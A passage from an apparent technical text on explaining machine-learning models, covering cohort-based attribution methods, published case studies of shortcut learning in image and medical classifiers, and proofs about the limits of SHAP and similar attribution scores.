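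The search alternates between clustering inputs into cohorts and explaining them. It picks a few inputs at random as centres, assigns every input to the nearest centre, and explains each input using only its own cohort. It then adds and removes centres to make the explanations within each cohort more alike. The new cohorts change the explanations, so the software recalculates the explanations and clusters again, stopping when several rounds bring no improvement. Because this loop may never converge, the software runs it from several random starts and keeps the best result.

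In a test on invented patients, the model used age and family history. CohEx found a group for whom family history mattered more. Methods that clustered LIME scores calculated over all patients did not, because those scores ranked age higher for almost everyone. Meng and colleagues measured locality by randomising some of a model's outputs outside each cohort and seeing how much the explanations changed. For a model of bicycle rentals, CohEx's explanations changed by 0.50 on the team's scale, compared with 2.5 to 3.6 for three other methods.

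However, CohEx's criterion doesn't necessarily find the groups one would want. If we split the lender's eight applications in two by a single feature, the first term of the formula is 1.5 for income, 5 for borrowing history and 6 for route. The criterion therefore favours the split by income, which leaves the opposite effects of the route mixed together. This happens because a SHAP value changes sign with the feature's own value. High and low incomes get +2 and −2 even though the model uses income the same way for everyone, and separating them removes more variation than separating first-time from repeat borrowers.

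### Cohort Shapley

The COMPAS figures come from cohort Shapley, which uses the word "cohort" differently. It doesn't divide a class into groups. Instead, it explains one target input by comparing it with smaller and smaller groups of real inputs. For a set *S* of features,

*v*(*S*) = average output of all observed inputs that are similar to the target on every feature in *S*

The Shapley formula then gives each feature a share of the difference between the average score in the target's group and the overall average. For the refused application, the average score starts at 2. Keeping only high incomes raises it to 4, then keeping only online applications leaves it at 4, and then keeping only repeat borrowers lowers it to 2. In this order, income gets +2, the route 0 and borrowing history −2. Averaging over all six orders gives +2, −0.5 and −1.5. These match the SHAP values because all eight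 combinations are equally common.

The results differ when some combinations of feature values don't occur. Mase and colleagues give the example of a model that computes *x*₁ − 2*x*₂ from yes-or-no features and ignores a third feature, *x*₃. If all eight combinations occur, *x*₃ scores 0. If one is impossible, *x*₃ becomes associated with the other two features and scores 0.03 for the target in their example. A cohort Shapley value therefore shows that a feature is associated with the output, not that the model relies on it.

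Mase and colleagues see this as an advantage when studying fairness, since a model can disadvantage a group through other features. COMPAS doesn't use race as an input. Its formula is secret, but cohort Shapley needs only its predictions. The researchers say these data are probably inadequate for judging the merits of COMPAS.

The user has to define similarity for each feature. In the COMPAS study, which used three age bands, defendants in the same band counted as similar in age. The groups shrink as more features have to match, and with many features the last groups may contain only the target.

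### R-LOCO and the failures of SHAP and LIME

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, argue that SHAP values and LIME scores are poor guides to single predictions even when all features are independent. One of their examples has six features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1:

*f* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ if *X*₆ ≤ 0, and *f* = *X*₃ + *X*₄ if *X*₆ > 0

For an input with *X*₆ below zero, *X*₁ = 0.2 and *X*₃ = 0.8, the output doesn't depend on *X*₃. But if *X*₃ is revealed before *X*₆, there is still an even chance that the output will depend on it, so it gets 0.4. If *X*₃ is revealed after *X*₆, it gets 0. Its SHAP value is the average, 0.2, which is higher than the 0.15 that *X*₁ gets by the same reasoning. Likewise, in the lender's model, borrowing history has a SHAP value of −0.5 for a repeat borrower who used another route, although changing it would not change the score.

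SHAP values explain why an output differs from the average over all inputs. *X*₃ does matter in half of those inputs, so the result is not a failure by that standard. But many people read SHAP values as a list of what the model used for this input, and for that purpose the result is wrong.

Amoukou and Brunel's alternative is R-LOCO, short for regional leave out covariates. It fits one model with all the features and another without feature *j*, and records for each input

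Δ*ⱼ* = error without feature *j* − error with all features

This gives each input a list of numbers, one per feature. R-LOCO clusters the lists, averages them within each cluster, and uses the averages as the explanation for every member. A new input gets the explanation of the cluster whose members are closest to it. Amoukou and Brunel prove that, for functions like the one above, if a cluster lies entirely within one region, its explanation doesn't depend on the formulas that apply in other regions.

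They tested this on three functions that switch between formulas. If an input's output depended on *k* features, they checked how many of those were among a method's top *k*, leaving out the features that control the switch. The averages over 50 runs, in percent, were:

| Method | Linear formulas | Curved formulas | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97 | 86 | 67 |
| R-LOCO, clustering the inputs instead of the lists | 89 | 74 | 65 |
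| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| One LOCO average for all inputs | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| LIME | 53 | 43 | 44 |
| SHAP | 41 | 30 | 44 |

R-LOCO was clearly the best, and most of its errors came from imperfect clusters. The number of clusters made little difference for the linear function, where fixed numbers from 2 to 20 gave 96% to 98%.

The figure of 41% for SHAP is suspiciously low, though. The linear function is the example above, where the exact SHAP score of a feature is 0.75 times its value if it is in the active formula and 0.25 times its value if it is in the inactive one. Ranking features by the size of these scores would identify about 80% of the relevant ones. The flaw in SHAP therefore explains some of the errors, but many of them probably come from how the experiment estimated or scored the SHAP values.

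Amoukou and Brunel point out that R-LOCO can't separate groups in which a feature has opposite effects, because a rise in error doesn't show whether the feature raised or lowered the output. If we treat the lender's score as the correct answer and use squared error, leaving out the route raises the error by 1 for every applicant. Leaving out income raises it by 4 for everyone, and leaving out borrowing history raises it by 4 for online applicants and 0 for the rest. R-LOCO would therefore separate online applicants from the others, but not first-time from repeat borrowers. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding the signed change in the output to each list, which would separate those two groups of borrowers.

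They also tested R-LOCO on two real datasets, about diabetes and Californian housing, by replacing the highest-ranked features with zeros and measuring how much worse the predictions became. Predictions worsened most with R-LOCO's ranking on the diabetes data, and for the top three features on the housing data. Clustering SHAP values did no better than ordinary SHAP values on the diabetes data. This fits the lender's case, where such clusters mainly reflect the value of the strongest feature.

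Because R-LOCO fits a new model without the feature, it measures how useful the feature is for prediction, not whether the original model relies on it. If homeowners are exactly the high-income applicants, a model without income can use home ownership instead. The error doesn't rise, so income scores 0 even if the original model depends on it entirely.

### GRANITE's regions of agreement

Herbinger and colleagues use GRANITE to trace disagreements between explanation methods to interactions and dependent features. They also use it to group inputs into regions where two chosen methods agree, since a simple explanation is accurate there.

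To remove interactions, the software compares each feature's effect when it is revealed first with its effect when it is revealed last. It squares the difference, averages the squares over the inputs and adds up the averages for all the features. In the lender's model, income contributes 0 and the other two features contribute 1 each, for a total of 2. Splitting by income leaves the total at 2, but splitting by borrowing history reduces it to 0 because the route has one fixed effect within each half.

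GRANITE finds such splits with a decision tree. It chooses the split point that reduces disagreement most, then repeats this within each part. Every region therefore has a readable definition, such as "working days after 6 a.m.", unlike a cluster of heatmaps. By default, GRANITE tries up to 40 split points per feature and requires at least 20 inputs per region. It also undoes splits that bring too little improvement.

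Herbinger and colleagues tested it on three types of model that predict hourly bicycle rentals from the time and the weather. They learned the regions on training data and measured the disagreement on test data. The table shows the percentage of disagreement that remained, as a range across the three models. Each level can double the number of regions.

| Disagreement due to | Measured on | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
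|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions | Model outputs | 26–30 | 10–12 | 3–4 |
| Interactions | Prediction error | 36–42 | 12–16 | 3–6 |
| Dependent features | Model outputs | 36–37 | 15–18 | 11–16 |
| Dependent features | Prediction error | 21–26 | 6–10 | 2–5 |

One split separated working days from non-working days. The model predicted peaks at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on non-working days, so an average over all days matched neither pattern.

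Katakam's objection that methods can agree and all be wrong has less force here. Herbinger and colleagues prove that the disagreement being reduced comes only from interactions between features, so reducing it makes the model's behaviour within a region simpler. The method suits effects that change abruptly, as between working days and weekends. If an effect changes gradually, for instance with temperature, agreement may require many regions, and the result is no longer a short summary.

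### How far to trust discovered groups

For the same eight applications, CohEx's criterion favours a split by income and R-LOCO's favours a split by route. GRANITE has a tie, because splitting by route also reduces the disagreement to 0. The splits differ because the methods define a similar explanation differently, and none of them is wrong. But only the split by borrowing history shows directly that applying online helps some people and hurts others. So the groups found depend partly on the method, and finding none doesn't show that a class is uniform.

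The number of groups is also uncertain. Anders and colleagues call choosing it a critical decision in any clustering, and CohEx and GRANITE leave the choice partly to the user.

Some methods find different groups when rerun on the same data. Meng and colleagues ran four methods repeatedly and compared the groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which is 100% for identical groupings and about 0 when two groupings agree no more than expected by chance. The four included VINE, which clusters the explanations alone; REPID, which splits the inputs with a decision tree; and a one-pass version of CohEx, which omits recalculation.

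| Data and explanation method | VINE | REPID | One-pass | CohEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented patients, LIME | 42% | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| Bicycle rentals, SHAP | 80% | 100% | 39% | 44% |
| Handwritten digits, DeepLIFT | 81% | 100% | 32% | 33% |
| Bicycle rentals, LIME | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

CohEx's cohorts varied considerably between runs, but its explanations of any fixed cohort were more stable than those of the other methods. The explanation method can matter more than the clustering, as the two rows for bicycle rentals show. REPID found identical groups every time with SHAP values and almost unrelated ones with LIME, probably because LIME's scores vary at random between runs. Even perfect agreement between runs on the same data doesn't show that new data would produce the same groups.

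Small groups are noisy, so their inputs can seem to share an explanation by chance. If a feature's score is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, all the scores in a group of four inputs will have the same sign one time in eight. The average of 20 such scores still typically differs from zero by about 0.11. Clustering often produces small groups. When Meng and colleagues divided 200 images of the digits 7 and 9 into four cohorts, three of the four that VINE produced contained very few images.

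Searching through many groups also produces chance findings. If an auditor tests 100 groups at the usual 5% level for an effect that doesn't exist, about five will seem to show it. Testing each group at the 0.05% level instead keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less.

This correction isn't enough if the groups come from the explanations being compared. For example, if scores follow a single bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are split at the middle, the two halves average about +0.8 and −0.8. With a large sample, the difference will be significant in any standard test, even though there is only one group. Testing on new data doesn't help if the new data are also split by their own scores.

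A rule that assigns inputs to groups by their features does help, because an auditor can apply it to new inputs. GRANITE's trees provide such a rule. For other methods, one can train a decision tree to predict each input's cluster. Amoukou and Brunel did this for their linear function, and the tree first split on the sign of *X*₆, the feature that controls the switch. An auditor can then edit the suspected feature in new inputs from each group. In the lender's model, the earlier edits to the route confirm the two groups without using any attribution scores.

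## Case reports of shortcuts found in working models

Researchers have found unintended shortcuts in many models. Typically, they notice something suspicious, use a summary over many inputs to see how widespread the pattern is, and then change the inputs or the data to test whether the model relies on the suspected feature. Some published cases lack the last step.

### A source tag on horse photographs

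Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small edge patterns in different parts of a picture and weighs them as evidence. The other was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. Neither classifier's score on the horse category suggested a problem. Average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures of the category above the rest, was 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network.

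Heatmaps of individual images raised the suspicion that the Fisher vector classifier was using a shortcut. For one photograph, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner. The researchers then found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection, and nobody had noticed them in almost a decade of use.

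When the researchers then removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse. These edits prove that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, but only for a few pictures. A comparison across the test set suggests that the effect was general. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in pictures with the tag than in pictures without it. The network did about equally well on both groups, so the gap probably didn't arise just because the tagged pictures were easier.

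SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into clusters, revealed four strategies that the Fisher vector classifier used for "horse". One relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures. The researchers already knew about the tag. But "horse" came first when they ranked the 20 categories by how clearly their heatmaps separated into clusters, so an auditor who followed the ranking without knowing about the tag would have checked "horse" first.

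A model can be more accurate on pictures that contain an object without relying on that object. Both classifiers recognised horses more reliably in pictures with hurdles, but according to the heatmaps, only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles. The network responded to the horse and the rider's knees. The hurdle pictures happened to show horses from the front in mid-jump, a pose the network recognised well, which would explain its higher accuracy on them. Nobody removed the hurdles to check, so this explanation is less certain than the one for the tag.

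The Fisher vector classifier also recognised boats mainly by the water around them. It classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane, while the network still found evidence of a boat in the wreck's outline. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The Fisher vector classifier keeps separate statistics for different parts of the picture, which makes it easy to learn that a tag or water appears near the bottom. The network had already learned about many animals and vehicles from ImageNet, so it needed such cues less.

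### Plain borders on aeroplane photographs

The network also had a shortcut, which the researchers missed when they inspected its heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye. They noticed it after SpRAy showed unusually large gaps between the eigenvalues for "aeroplane". In one small cluster, the heatmaps highlighted the top and bottom edges of the picture instead of the aeroplane.

The way the developers prepared the pictures caused this. The network accepts only square inputs, so they had padded non-square pictures by repeating the pixels at the border. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produces bands of plain blue.

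To test whether the network relied on these bands, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the pictures square in other ways and measured the average change in the "aeroplane" score. For aeroplane photographs, every alternative lowered the score: random noise lowered it most, a random plain colour less, and sky blue much less than either. For photographs of other things, plain strips in a suitable colour raised the "aeroplane" score, while noise lowered it. The rise was larger for the roughly 3,800 landscape pictures, which have strips at the top and bottom, than for the roughly 900 portrait pictures, which have them at the sides.

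The results for photographs of other things are more convincing, because the score rose without any aeroplane in the picture. Most of the network's aeroplane heatmaps highlighted the aeroplane, so it didn't depend mainly on the border strips, but the researchers warn that it might raise many false alarms if used with a camera pointed at the sky. Checking the original photographs could not have revealed this shortcut, because the developers added the strips later.

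### Skull-stripping in Alzheimer's scans

Image preparation can also affect medical models. Before analysing a brain scan, researchers often use software to remove the skull and everything else around the brain. This step, called skull-stripping, leaves the brain with an artificially sharp outline. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) suspected that neural networks were using this outline to recognise Alzheimer's disease.

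The researchers took 990 scans of 159 patients and 990 scans of 201 healthy people of similar age and sex from the widely used ADNI research database. They prepared eight versions of each scan, with or without skull-stripping, and in the original greys or in black and white at one of three brightness thresholds. Converting a scan to black and white removes the contrast between grey and white matter but keeps much of the brain's shape. They trained the same type of network on each version up to 30 times, then tested the networks on 759 more scans from two Austrian studies.

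The table shows the average AUC, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy person. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Version of the scans | Whole head, ADNI | Whole head, Austria | Skull-stripped, ADNI | Skull-stripped, Austria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original greys | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
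| Black and white, low threshold | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Black and white, medium threshold | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Black and white, high threshold | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

On the ADNI scans, skull-stripping raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.82, and then converting the scans to black and white made little difference. So a network can reach this performance from shape alone. But the researchers trained a new network for each version, so the result doesn't prove that the network trained on skull-stripped grey scans ignored the greys. To test that, they would have had to give altered scans to the same trained network. The evidence about that network comes from its heatmaps, which mostly highlighted the edge of the brain and resembled the heatmaps of networks trained on skull-stripped black-and-white scans (correlations of 0.51 to 0.58) more than those of networks trained on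 whole heads (0.08 to 0.23).

Whether the outline is a shortcut is debatable, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and, as Tinauer and colleagues acknowledge, the brain's size and shape are real signs of the disease. The Austrian scans are a better reason for concern, since skull-stripping improved the AUC by only 0.01 on them, compared with 0.11 on the ADNI scans. The researchers found that skull-stripping had introduced a systematic difference in measured brain volume between the two sources, which could explain why the benefit was so much smaller on the Austrian scans.

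In *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), the same team studied another kind of scan, which measures a magnetic property that reflects the amount of iron in brain tissue. The dataset had 226 scans of patients and 226 of healthy people. A network trained on skull-stripped scans was 77.0% accurate. On scans that included the skull, a network was 75.9% accurate when its training rewarded it for placing relevance inside the brain, and 64.2% accurate without that reward.

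SpRAy revealed a difference between the two better networks that their accuracy did not show. After the team aligned the heatmaps to a standard brain, only the specially trained network's heatmaps formed clusters that matched the division between patients and healthy people. One cluster consisted entirely of patients and highlighted the right basal ganglia, where iron often builds up in Alzheimer's disease.

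This evidence is encouraging, but it consists only of heatmaps. Nobody edited the scans to test whether the iron signal affected the network's predictions. The special training also rewarded the network for producing roughly this kind of heatmap. Anders and colleagues warn that a model's heatmaps can change almost arbitrarily while its predictions stay the same, so training a model to produce better heatmaps doesn't guarantee that it uses better features.

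### Hospitals and scanners in X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Of these, 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana University's network. A neural network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both combined. But its AUC was 0.805 on images from Mount Sinai alone, 0.733 on images from the NIH alone and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

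The combined figure was so high because the hospital an image comes from is a good predictor of pneumonia. Ranking all Mount Sinai images above all NIH images, by hospital alone, gives an AUC of 0.861. The researchers therefore trained another network to recognise the hospital, which it did correctly for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images.

Heatmaps for 100 NIH images showed especially strong evidence of the hospital in the corners, where technicians place metal tokens that mark the left or right side. Removing the tokens would not have solved the problem, because an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough for the model to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

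A network that can recognise the hospital doesn't necessarily use that information to predict pneumonia. Zech and colleagues tested whether networks do so by training them on five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. The overall rate of pneumonia was 5% in every set, and only the split of cases between the two systems changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
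|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from those hospitals. With greater imbalance, networks scored better on images from the original hospitals but worse on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images showed pneumonia. The pattern is still good evidence that the imbalance led the networks to use the hospital as a shortcut, although it doesn't show which visual cues they used.

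Training on data from a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid this. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 Mount Sinai images came from a ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed only afterwards that the two settings used different brands of scanner, and that the hospital stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours.

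Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, tested how much of one network's success depended on patient and hospital variables. They had 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients, and 3% of the images showed a fracture. A network trained on these images predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The researchers also trained networks to predict 19 patient and hospital variables from the X-rays. All 19 could be predicted, including the scanner model (AUC 1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). Hospital variables alone predicted fractures better (0.89) than the images did.

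The researchers tested the unchanged fracture network on new sets of patients, each with just over 400 X-rays, about half with a fracture. The AUC was 0.77 when the patients without fractures were chosen at random, 0.76 when they matched the fracture patients in age and sex, and 0.67 when they also matched in weight for height, pain and recent falls. When they matched in the hospital variables too, the AUC was 0.52, which is no better than guessing. The matched patients are edge cases from existing data, because they have the circumstances that usually accompany a fracture but not the fracture.

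The network had apparently learned to recognise patients who were likely to have a fracture, but very little about fractures themselves. A doctor who already knows that an elderly patient has fallen would therefore count the same evidence twice by also trusting the network's score.

Badgeley and colleagues also tested a hip-fracture detector that Gale and colleagues had built. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched patients. Badgeley's team had fewer variables to match on for this model, so the test was less thorough, but it shows that a detector can pass this kind of test.

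### Smokers, carrots and inflammation

Averaging feature importance within cohorts can suggest problems in models of tabular data, but the averages are easy to misread. In *Interpreting Inflammation Prediction Model via Tag-based Cohort Explanation*, Meng, Larke and colleagues (2024) used data on 19,460 participants in an American health survey. Their model used diet, health and background to predict whether a person had a high or low level of a protein that indicates inflammation. It was right 76.4% of the time and relied most on body mass index.

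The researchers calculated SHAP values for 2,582 people and sorted them into four cohorts with similar values for 17 types of food. The members of each cohort shared at least two traits, such as being female and never having smoked. In the two cohorts of people who had smoked, seeds, dried fruit, carrots and tomatoes had higher SHAP values than average, so they raised the predicted inflammation more or lowered it less. Meng and colleagues concluded that the model predicts less benefit from fruit and vegetables for smokers, and cited research showing that smokers need more vitamin C.

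The analysis did not rule out a simpler explanation. A food's SHAP value depends on how much of it someone eats. If the model treats carrots as equally protective for everyone, people who eat few carrots will have higher SHAP values for carrots. Smokers could therefore differ from the average just because they eat fewer vegetables. One could check this by raising the recorded carrot intake by the same amount for smokers and similar non-smokers, and seeing whether the model's output changes less for the smokers.

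The researchers compared their findings with published research instead. This is weak support, because people can often find a plausible reason for a pattern after seeing it. The researchers had no such reason for why alcoholic drinks raised the prediction most among women who had never smoked. They suggested that an unrecorded factor or a bias in the model might be responsible. The pattern could reflect a shortcut, but they did not test this with an intervention.

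### Physicians and altered skin images

Someone without medical training may not recognise a shortcut in a medical image even when a method reveals it. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore combined image generators with physicians' knowledge in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, which examined classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from conditions that look like it. The generators produced counterfactual versions of the images, and dermatologists described what had changed. The published version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), covers both ordinary clinical photographs and dermoscopic images, which are taken through a special magnifier.

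A generator may change several features at once, so each difference that a dermatologist lists still needs to be tested with a separate edit. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, says the same approach could work in radiology and pathology.

### Different kinds of proof, and no detection rate

How much a case proves about a model depends on what the researchers changed.

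| What changed | Cases | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The input to a trained model | Horse tag, aeroplane borders, skin images | The model relies on something in the edit |
| The choice of test patients | Hip fractures | The model's success depends on the matched variables as a group |
| The training data | Pneumonia, skull-stripping | Networks trained on such data perform differently |
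| Nothing | Iron scans, inflammation | The explanation suggests something to test |

Even the best-supported cases don't show how often these methods work. Researchers can report only the shortcuts they find, so the number they miss is unknown. They also have little reason to write about a suspicious cluster that turned out to be harmless, so the number of false alarms is unknown too. Gale and colleagues' fracture detector is a rare published example in which a search found no shortcut, but that search covered only the recorded variables.

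Some reports describe near misses. Experts in heatmaps overlooked the aeroplane borders, and the pneumonia researchers at first overlooked the inverted colours. Anders and colleagues say that inspecting heatmaps by eye depends on the examiner's perception and knowledge of the subject. Calculating a detection rate requires a set of models whose shortcuts are known before the search begins.

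## What has been proved about attribution scores and their averages

Even without a detection rate, mathematical proofs can establish whether an explanation method can miss a feature, and under which assumptions it cannot. The main results show that two common inferences from SHAP values and similar scores can be completely wrong. The first is that a feature with a small average score hardly matters, and the second is that a feature's score shows how the output would respond if the feature changed.

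### Dropping features with a low average

Many researchers treat the features with the lowest absolute mean SHAP values as unimportant. *MinShap* (2026) points out that such rankings use a cut-off the user picks and generally lack statistical guarantees. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ask whether even an average of exactly zero would justify ignoring a feature.

By their definition, one can discard feature *i* over a set of inputs if any two inputs in the set that agree on all the other features have the same output:

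if *xⱼ* = *x*′*ⱼ* for every *j* ≠ *i*, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′)

One could then work out every output without knowing feature *i*, but the model may still use that feature. If the homeowners in a lender's file are exactly the high-income applicants, no two applicants differ only in income. One can then work out every output in that file without knowing income, even if the model uses nothing else, because home ownership shows which applicants have high incomes.

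Their counterexample has two features, and the data form a ring when plotted. Points on the ring with the same value of feature 2 can have different outputs, so one can't discard feature 1. Yet feature 1's SHAP value is exactly zero at every point.

The cause is marginal sampling, which combines the first feature of one data point with the second feature of another. The combined point often falls in the hole or outside the ring, where the function's outputs never affect a real prediction but do affect the SHAP values. The researchers used a linear program, a standard optimisation method, to choose these outputs so that feature 1's contributions cancel. This works because every SHAP value is a weighted sum of outputs, so requiring feature 1's SHAP values to be zero on the ring gives a set of linear equations.

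A smaller case is easy to check by hand. Suppose a dataset contains only three kinds of input, all equally common, and the model also has outputs for the three combinations that never occur.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | In the data | Output | SHAP value of *x*₁ | SHAP value of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | no | −5 | −3 | −2 |
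| 1 | 1 | no | 5 | +3 | +2 |
| 2 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the first row, the calculation starts from the average output over the data, which is 0. If *x*₁ = 0 is revealed first, *x*₂ is 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, so the expected output is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−5) = −1, and *x*₁ gets −1. If *x*₂ = 0 is revealed first, the expected output is the average of 1, −1 and 0, which is 0. Revealing *x*₁ then raises it to 1, so *x*₁ gets +1. Averaging the two orders gives *x*₁ a score of 0.

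On the real inputs, *x*₁ scores 0 throughout, although changing it from 0 to 1 in the first row changes the output from 1 to −1. *x*₂ gets all the credit, although *x*₁ alone determines the output on these data. The average therefore ranks the two features the wrong way round for anyone interested in real inputs. Conditional sampling gets this example right, with values of 1, −1 and 0 for *x*₁ and zeros for *x*₂. But it can give credit to a feature that the model does not use, as it did with home ownership.

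### Shuffling the columns

The last three rows of the table, where *x*₁ has values of −3 and +3, suggest the remedy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define an extended distribution, in which each feature keeps its own spread of values but is independent of the others. They prove that one can discard a feature across all the combinations in this distribution if and only if its SHAP value is zero for every combination. The real inputs are among these combinations, so a feature that meets this condition is safe to drop for them too.

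The general proof needs advanced algebra, but two features take only a few lines. In the notation used earlier for SHAP values, the value of *x*₁ is

φ₁ = ½ [*v*({1}) − *v*(∅)] + ½ [*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) − *v*({2})]

If this is zero for every combination, then

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *v*({2}) − *v*({1}) + *v*(∅)

If we keep *x*₁ fixed and average both sides over *x*₂, the left side becomes *v*({1}) by definition, so 2*v*({1}) equals *v*(∅) plus the average of *v*({2}). Neither term depends on *x*₁, so *v*({1}) is the same for every *x*₁, and *f* depends only on *x*₂. On the ring, the argument fails at the averaging step because the equation holds only for combinations that occur in the data.

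In practice, one shuffles each column of the data table independently, computes SHAP values for the shuffled rows with the shuffled table as the comparison data, and averages their absolute values. This requires no changes to the SHAP software. In the small example, the average for *x*₁ rises from 0 to 2/3.

Real averages are rarely exactly zero, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove a version for small ones. Suppose the outputs lie between 0 and 1, there are *d* features, and the average absolute SHAP value of feature *i* over the extended distribution is at most ε. Then some function *g* that doesn't use feature *i* satisfies

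average of [*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)]² over the extended distribution < *d*²ε

A similar bound holds for Kernel SHAP, with an extra term for sampling error. This bound holds even if Kernel SHAP approximates the true SHAP values poorly, which is useful because nobody has proved how accurate the approximation is.

The bound is weak, though, because always answering 0.5 already guarantees a squared error of at most 0.25. The theorem therefore adds nothing unless ε is below 1/(4d²), or about 0.0006 with 20 features. To guarantee an average squared error below 0.01 with 20 features, the average SHAP value would have to be 0.000025 or less. In many cases the real error is much smaller than the bound. With the lender's scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the application route has an average of 0.0625, which gives a bound of 0.56, useless because it is above 0.25. The best function without the route has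 an error of only 0.016. But that function gives the refused high-income applicant a score of 3 on the original scale, which is an approval, so a small average error can still change the decision for the applicant to whom the feature matters most.

The bound also applies to shuffled data, not real data. If two features always have the same value, and that value is equally likely to be any of 100, only 1% of the shuffled combinations could be real. An average squared error of 0.01 over the shuffled data could then mean an error of 1 on every real input and none elsewhere.

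A drawback of shuffling is that it involves explaining off-distribution inputs, where training did little to determine the model's behaviour. But ordinary marginal SHAP already runs the model on such inputs, and the ring shows what can happen if one then looks only at the values for real data. Shuffling can also make a feature look important because of combinations that never occur. In the small example, *x*₂ still has an average of 8/9 after shuffling. A researcher who uses the method to drop features will therefore sometimes keep one needlessly, which is usually less harmful than dropping one that matters. Shuffled averages are less suitable for describing which features matter in real use.

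Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for dropping features. They note that scientists mostly use the averages to pick out the top features and are careful about discarding the rest. The ring is an artificial function, so it shows that the failure is possible but not that it is common in trained models.

### Complete and linear methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study the other inference, from a feature's score to the effect of changing it. Their theorem covers every method with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up as those of integrated gradients do, although the baseline may also be a whole dataset:

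Σ*ⱼ* φ*ⱼ* = *f*(*x*) − average of *f* over the baseline

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, *f*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f_d*(*x_d*), feature *j* gets the score it would get if *fⱼ* were the whole model. Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, while plain gradients and LIME do not.

For a model that is such a sum, the two properties leave no choice about the scores:

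φ*ⱼ* = *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) − average of *fⱼ* over the baseline

The score compares the feature's contribution at the input with its contribution at the baseline. It contains no information about what happens just above or just below the input. Two invented models that score loan applications by income alone, with straight lines between the listed points, show the consequence:

| Income (thousands) | Model A | Model B |
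|---|---|---|
| 20 (baseline) | 6 | 6 |
| 40 | 9 | 11 |
| 50 (the applicant) | 10 | 10 |
| 60 | 11 | 9 |

Income gets a score of 10 − 6 = +4 in both models, but a rise in income would help this applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. If both models gave the baseline applicant 14 points instead of 6, the score would be −4 in both, and their behaviour near this applicant would be the same as before. The score can therefore take any value, whatever the model's behaviour near the applicant.

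### The test that no score can pass

Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a hypothesis test. The user wants to know whether a model behaves in one way near an input (say, its output rises with income) or in another (it falls), and has to decide from the attribution scores alone. Any decision rule is allowed, including one that involves chance. Two numbers measure its quality:

specificity = lowest probability of answering "rises", over all models in the class with the rising behaviour

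sensitivity = lowest probability of answering "falls", over all models in the class with the falling behaviour

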